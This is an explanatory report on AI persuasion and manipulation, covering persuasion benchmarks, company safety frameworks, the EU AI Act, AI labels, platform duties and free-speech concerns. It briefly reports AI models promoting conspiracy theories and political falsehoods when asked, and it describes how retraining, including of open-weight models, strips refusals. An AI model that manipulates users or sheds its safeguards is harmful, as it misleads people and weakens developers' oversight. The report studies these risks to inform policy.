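Persuasiveness does not appear to be a single ability, because tests of it rank models in quite different orders. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged only 0.25 across the eight tests that gave reliable results. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

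Random error explains little of this disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The tests mostly agreed that the smallest models were poor persuaders. But the average correlation was zero among the five models that the researchers accessed through company services, which included the most capable ones. Five is a small sample, but these are the models that regulators worry about most.

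Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A refusal scored zero, the same as a failed attempt, so a very persuasive model could come last because it declined to take part. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation to 0.34.

The type of task may matter too. Scores on the five tests of rational persuasion were moderately correlated with each other (0.56 on average), while scores on the three reliable tests of manipulation were almost uncorrelated (0.03). With only eight tests, this pattern could be due to chance. Scores on most of the rational persuasion tests also tracked the models' general ability, which may explain some of the correlation between them.

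A low manipulation score can mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it refused to try. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks and reporting refusals separately. Developers can also test a version of the model from before its final safety training, which outsiders usually can't do. Whether a model will attempt manipulation matters more for ordinary users, and how well it can manipulate matters more if someone steals it or removes its safeguards.

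### What the safety frameworks cover

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

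OpenAI said it would now track only risks whose harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the risks of persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole.

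That reasoning is somewhat convincing, because false beliefs usually do harm slowly and through other people's decisions, which leaves time to correct them. It is less convincing for an election, which a country can't easily rerun once voters learn the truth, or for a false belief that leads many people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic.

OpenAI could also have kept persuasion on a second list, for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve more research. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to its omission from this list and called the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework.

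In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, but sets risk levels only for other dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This makes sense for influence operations, which a company can recognise only once they have begun, but less sense for a model that misleads ordinary users, because tests can reveal the problem before anyone is harmed.

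In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company said the threshold put into practice its research on how AI manipulates people. The current version of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. It also added earlier warning levels for some other dangers, but not for manipulation.

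Google DeepMind also says that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it keeps the category and uses these points to argue against very costly security. Keeping it seems better, since a company that continues to measure a risk is more likely to notice if it grows. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, points out that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

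After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that similar frameworks at other labs, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, did not include it either. The EU's code of practice for AI developers has since listed harmful manipulation among the risks its signatories commit to assess.

The risks a developer's framework covers are a poor guide to how its models behave. Gemini 3 Pro readily promoted conspiracy theories even though its developer had a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's models seem to have become much less likely to comply with requests to mislead people. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, while the later Claude Fable 5.1 declined most requests to support false claims, though the tasks were different and the comparison is rough.

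### Who decides what is true?

A model can't refuse to argue for falsehoods unless someone decides what counts as one. That decision is easy for the claim that vaccines contain tracking chips, but much harder for claims about the effects of a minimum wage, on which economists disagree. Experts are also sometimes wrong, and a mistaken rule in a popular assistant would affect all its users at once.

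Developers can avoid many of these disputes by making rules about how a model argues instead of which conclusions it argues for. El-Sayed and colleagues favour this approach partly because more people agree that manipulation is wrong than agree on which outcomes are harmful. For instance, a model could help either side in a debate about closing a bridge, but refuse to make up accident figures for either.

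Even with this rule, someone has to decide which accident figures are reliable, and true figures can mislead if the model leaves out others. A sensible policy would be for the model to refuse to defend a claim only when the evidence against it is very strong, and otherwise to give sources and describe the disagreement. Outsiders could check for bias by asking a model to defend equally weak claims from the left and the right, and comparing how often it refuses each.

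### Could refusals silence honest campaigners?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company also promises users the "intellectual freedom" to debate without arbitrary restrictions. A model that refused to write anything one-sided would break that promise, and could not draft a lawyer's argument or a student's debate speech.

In tests so far, most of the requests that models refused were for manipulation. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational persuasion tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. A model can evidently argue persuasively and still refuse to deceive. But the tests didn't ask for leaflets about real candidates, and developers may be more cautious about those.

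Bans on political campaigning threaten honest advocacy more, because they restrict accurate arguments as well as false ones. A residents' association lobbying its council about a bridge might follow the rule and lose a cheap source of help, while a dishonest group could lie about its purpose. A ban on invented evidence, fake residents and hidden automation would target the harmful conduct more precisely, but would take more work to enforce.

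Some people also have good reasons to ask for falsehoods. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the false claims in their experiment on teaching people to recognise misinformation, and a novelist may need a character who lies convincingly. A model could often help by writing a short, clearly labelled example. Researchers who need realistic falsehoods in bulk could get special access after the developer checks who they are.

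### Models that anyone can change

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can monitor conversations and change the safeguards. The developer of an open model publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so anyone can run it privately. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model.

Developers can still train open models to refuse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Such training helps when people use the model unmodified, but someone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Even GPT-4o, a closed model, lost nearly all its safeguards when researchers retrained it for a conspiracy experiment. A company can refuse to retrain its closed models for a customer, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

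A propagandist doesn't need the best model, since even one small enough to run on a laptop can be highly persuasive when a second model chooses its replies.

Weak safeguards on one model can also lower the standard for others. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is safe enough, it considers whether other public models have the same ability and fewer protections. If they do, it reasons that its own release adds little risk. This makes sense for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

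Safeguards that only some developers adopt protect ordinary users much better than they stop propagandists. Suppose there are five equally popular assistants, and four refuse to mislead people. A propagandist will use the fifth and lose almost nothing. But most people don't choose an assistant because it lacks safeguards, so the safeguards on the other four still protect about four-fifths of users.

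## What can laws, platforms and public bodies do?

Laws can reach developers and propagandists who won't restrain themselves, but few current laws would stop a chatbot from winning votes with false claims. The European Union bans AI manipulation only where significant harm is likely, and its newest rules mainly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. In trials, such labels have done little to make AI-written messages less persuasive. Notes that volunteers add to false posts slow their spread, but usually arrive late. Stronger measures would often require officials to decide what is true, which could suppress accurate speech as well as lies.

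### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met.

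The table applies them to two invented cases. In one, a seller's chatbot tells cancer patients that ginger works better than chemotherapy. In the other, a campaign's chatbot makes up accident figures before a local vote on closing an old bridge to cars.

| Condition | Ginger seller | Bridge campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, false medical claims | Yes, false statistics |
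| The technique aims to distort people's decisions substantially, or has that effect | Yes, if patients give up treatment | Probably, if it aims to change votes |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Yes, to patients' health | Doubtful |

The last condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet in politics. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a voter misled about a bridge may suffer none of these. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about political targeting, which could affect citizens significantly without doing them significant harm.

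The bans could arguably be read more broadly, because the Commission treats the number of people affected and the permanence of the harm as relevant, and accepts that harm to society can add to harm to individuals. A chatbot that gave a million people the wrong polling date would be a stronger case than one that gave false information about a bridge. But the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

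The ban doesn't require intent, so it can apply to a model that learned to manipulate because its training rewarded manipulation. Ordinary hallucinations usually fall outside it, provided the company has warned users, taken precautions and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

The Commission also exempts "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion but is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. It expects targeted political adverts that follow the EU's separate advertising rules to qualify. An honest campaign chatbot should therefore be exempt. The bridge campaign's chatbot doesn't qualify, but without significant harm the ban doesn't cover it either. Much of the political misinformation that chatbots produced in experiments would probably also be neither exempt nor banned.

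The ban could go further than fact-checkers can by covering paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can still be misleading if the way it is presented distorts a person's decision.

Proving a violation will be difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and partly subjective, and an authority must show a plausible link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The authority can act before the harm happens, though, and will usually consider the effect on an average person in the targeted group. Randomised experiments measure almost exactly this effect, so regulators could commission one on a suspect chatbot instead of searching for individual victims.

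### Telling people when they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the same Act covers many more systems and asks much less of them.

| Who | What they must do | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply chatbots | Make sure users know they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
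| Organisations that publish deepfakes | Label them | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label it, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

The four-month extension for marking output came from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. That delay has little effect on chatbots because, according to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), the Act has not so far classed them as high-risk.

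Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its turnover. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out that Article 50 doesn't restrict what people use AI for. A chatbot that tells users it is a machine may still argue for almost anything. The exemption for reviewed text spares newspapers from labelling every article that a journalist edited with AI, but a propagandist who reads each article before publishing it could claim the same exemption. Someone running fake accounts from abroad will probably ignore Article 50.

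Developers have begun to add watermarks to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models, with a mark that can't be traced to a user or conversation. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead work on drafting the code, told Euractiv that watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold for watermarking at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most posts from a network of fake residents would be shorter than that.

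### Do labels weaken a message?

In the best direct test, labeling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

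The label's wording may have made the AI's messages more persuasive, because "expert" suggests authority even though the label also discloses that the source is a machine. The messages were also arguments about policy rather than falsehoods, so the trial can't show whether a label helps people reject a lie.

A second experiment suggests that labels disclosing AI may make people worse at telling true claims from false ones. Lin and Zhang had 433 people judge correct and false science posts, with and without a label. The label made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. One experiment on science posts isn't enough to reject labelling in general, especially since the International Panel on the Information Environment found that labels slightly reduce credibility on average. But the effects varied so much that, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, labels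 aren't reliable by themselves.

Labels probably do little because readers who know that AI wrote a text still don't know whether it is true. Orchinik and Rand tested warnings that were more specific about a chatbot's weaknesses, and these reduced its influence. Article 50 doesn't require such specific warnings. A law could require them, but they might also make people doubt accurate chatbots.

Disclosure is more useful against fake residents, because they deceive people about who is speaking. Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages, so their result doesn't count against using it this way.

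### American state laws

The United States has no general federal requirement to label AI content. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that Congress considered two bills in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, and passed neither. States have written their own rules instead.

Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot online to mislead someone about whether it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. Another California law, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human.

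These laws protect people from being tricked into thinking a chatbot is human, but they are unlikely to make a chatbot much less persuasive to people who know it is an AI. In the election experiments, chatbots changed many people's views without hiding that they were AI.

By 2025, more than half of US states also had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Most require a disclaimer, and some ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before a vote. These laws mainly cover fake images, audio and video, so they usually wouldn't apply to invented statistics in a chatbot's written answer.

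In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two of California's election deepfake laws. One restricted too much protected speech, and the other conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A general ban on AI-written political falsehoods would raise a more serious free speech problem, because it would restrict ordinary written argument.

### Fake accounts and the duties of platforms

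The EU's Digital Services Act applies to the services that carry messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to society and take steps to reduce them. They must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including by automated accounts. The Act also bans online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users.

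This approach suits covert networks because a platform can remove fake accounts for how they behave, whether or not their claims are true. But AI agents may be harder to detect than older networks, and a platform that removes accounts on weaker evidence will also remove more accounts that belong to real people.

Platforms could instead make accounts harder to create. If an account costs 10 cents to set up, 1,000 fake residents cost $100. At $5 each they cost $5,000, which might deter a local campaign but not a government. Checking everyone's identity would stop more fake accounts, but it would also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees who criticise their boss.

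A badge that looks like proof of identity can make deception easier. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected that anyone could buy X's "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. It also said X had obstructed researchers' access to its data.

The Act is less suited to private conversations with chatbots. It governs chatbots built into a large platform or search engine, but the European Commission recognises that companies that aren't online intermediaries may offer them too. The AI Act has to cover those chatbots.

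### Notes written by users

Many platforms used to rely on professional fact-checkers, but some have turned to their own users. On X, volunteers propose notes that add context to misleading posts. X publishes a note only when people who have usually disagreed in the past rate it as helpful. A note on a post about the bridge would therefore need support from drivers as well as cyclists. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025 when it dropped its fact-checking partners there.

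The notes work when people see them in time. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. After a note appeared, a post received about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have, but over the post's whole life it received only about 12% fewer. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had already happened by the time a note appeared. If notes had appeared halfway through the reposting, they would have prevented nearly twice as many reposts.

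Chuai and colleagues (2024) had earlier found no clear sign that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and they attributed this to the same delay. A 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that X had published fewer than one in ten submitted notes.

AI could speed this up. In 2025, X began letting AI programs draft notes, although people still decide which ones to publish. Getting raters to agree is harder than drafting. Raters with different politics will be slow to agree on a note about a divisive claim, and those claims are often the ones that matter most before a vote. Convincing fake accounts could also join as raters, build up a record of disagreeing with one another, and then approve the notes their operator wants.

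*The Great Retreat* (2026), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, recommends combining volunteers' notes with professional checks. This makes sense because professionals can investigate claims that volunteers only argue about. But the paper also describes companies withdrawing from fact-checking. Google, for instance, no longer shows fact-checks as a special feature in its search results.

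Neither kind of check covers chatbot conversations. A chatbot's false answer usually has only one reader, without the thousands who can see a false post and might correct it.

### Informing the public and watching the platforms

The International Panel on the Information Environment recommends informing people before they encounter misinformation. Its scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka suggest brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy. They argue that even a modest effect would matter on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. It would if people keep paying attention to the messages, but a public body should check before sending them that they don't also make people doubt accurate answers.

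The Panel recommends testing the design, wording and timing of labels on different audiences before introducing them. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also want independent researchers to get platform data sooner, and want governments to fund research outside the United States and Western Europe before claiming that a policy works globally. Research takes years and new models arrive within months, so a government that waits until the research is complete will be regulating old systems.

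The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some of the data held by the largest platforms. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* describes the platforms' compliance as inconsistent. The study it reports on, funded by the European Media and Information Fund, measured how much misinformation people see on different platforms. The researchers tried to sort posts with GPT-4o-mini, but it was right only 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the language, so human fact-checkers made the final decisions.

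*Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (Vincent and Crisan, 2026) repeated the exercise on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, with consistent results. Regular measurement like this could show whether a platform's safeguards are working, without relying on the platform's own account. It covers misinformation from any source, so it can't show how much AI has added.

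Chatbots need a different kind of monitoring because their conversations are private, and sharing those conversations with researchers would expose users' health worries and political views. An independent body could instead put the same questions to every major assistant each month, in many languages and with some repeated follow-up questions. It could publish the results and watch for sudden changes after a company updates its model. Schroeder and colleagues, in their paper on AI swarms, propose an international observatory for influence operations, backed by the United Nations. The observatory could compare evidence from several platforms, which is useful when a campaign runs across all of them. Its independence would be hard to guarantee, since some UN members run influence operations themselves.

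### Can the EU enforce its rules?

Under the AI Act, national authorities can open cases on their own initiative. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. The risks the office covers include "harmful manipulation", according to the Commission, quoted in *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, argues that the Act has no audit or enforcement in practice beyond responding to complaints, which is wrong as a description of the law.

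The criticism applies better to the EU's capacity to enforce the Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 reports that by March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025. Denmark still hadn't named its national supervisor in August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A Dane misled by a manipulative chatbot would therefore have had no national supervisor to complain to, despite having rights under the Act.

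Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious OpenAI security incident from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement continued in October. Four months is too short to judge the new powers, and companies may change their products before anyone fines them. But manipulation is harder to spot from outside than a missing label, so a small regulator may well spend its time on labels.

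### The free-speech objection

More enforcement also gives the state more power, and governments have an interest in what people believe about them. An official with the power to punish false claims about a bridge can also use it against accurate claims that the council dislikes. Even honest officials make mistakes, and people who fear a fine may stay silent about things that turn out to be true.

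A law against misinformation can give a government power over its opponents' speech, even in a country with working courts. Under a 2019 law in Singapore, ministers can order people to attach a correction to statements the ministers consider false, and several of the first orders went to opposition politicians. Recipients can appeal to a court, but by then the government's correction has already appeared.

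American constitutional law largely rules out such powers. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. States can still punish fraud, defamation and perjury, where a lie does a particular kind of harm. Courts have not settled whether the same protection extends to a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech. But people who use chatbots to write or read political arguments have rights too, so the constitutional objection would remain even if the chatbot did not count as a speaker.

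Defenders of regulation reply that falsehoods also undermine free choice, and that the usual remedy, rebuttal by others, works badly when nobody else can hear the claim. This argument is strongest for private conversations with chatbots. It justifies making those conversations easier to audit, but not letting a minister decide which answers are acceptable.

A government can also publish reliable information in languages where little exists, pay for independent research and support local journalism, all without restricting speech. The OECD says its recommendation on information integrity complements international guarantees of free expression and a free press. Public money can still buy influence, so independent bodies would need to decide who receives it.

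The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* warns that exaggerated accounts of AI's effect on elections could lead to poor policies and reduce trust in democracy. The lack of good evidence for mass persuasion so far makes it hard to justify broad new powers over political speech. That lack of evidence is a weaker argument against rules on conduct, such as a ban on inventing 300 residents, which a council can enforce without deciding whether the bridge is safe.
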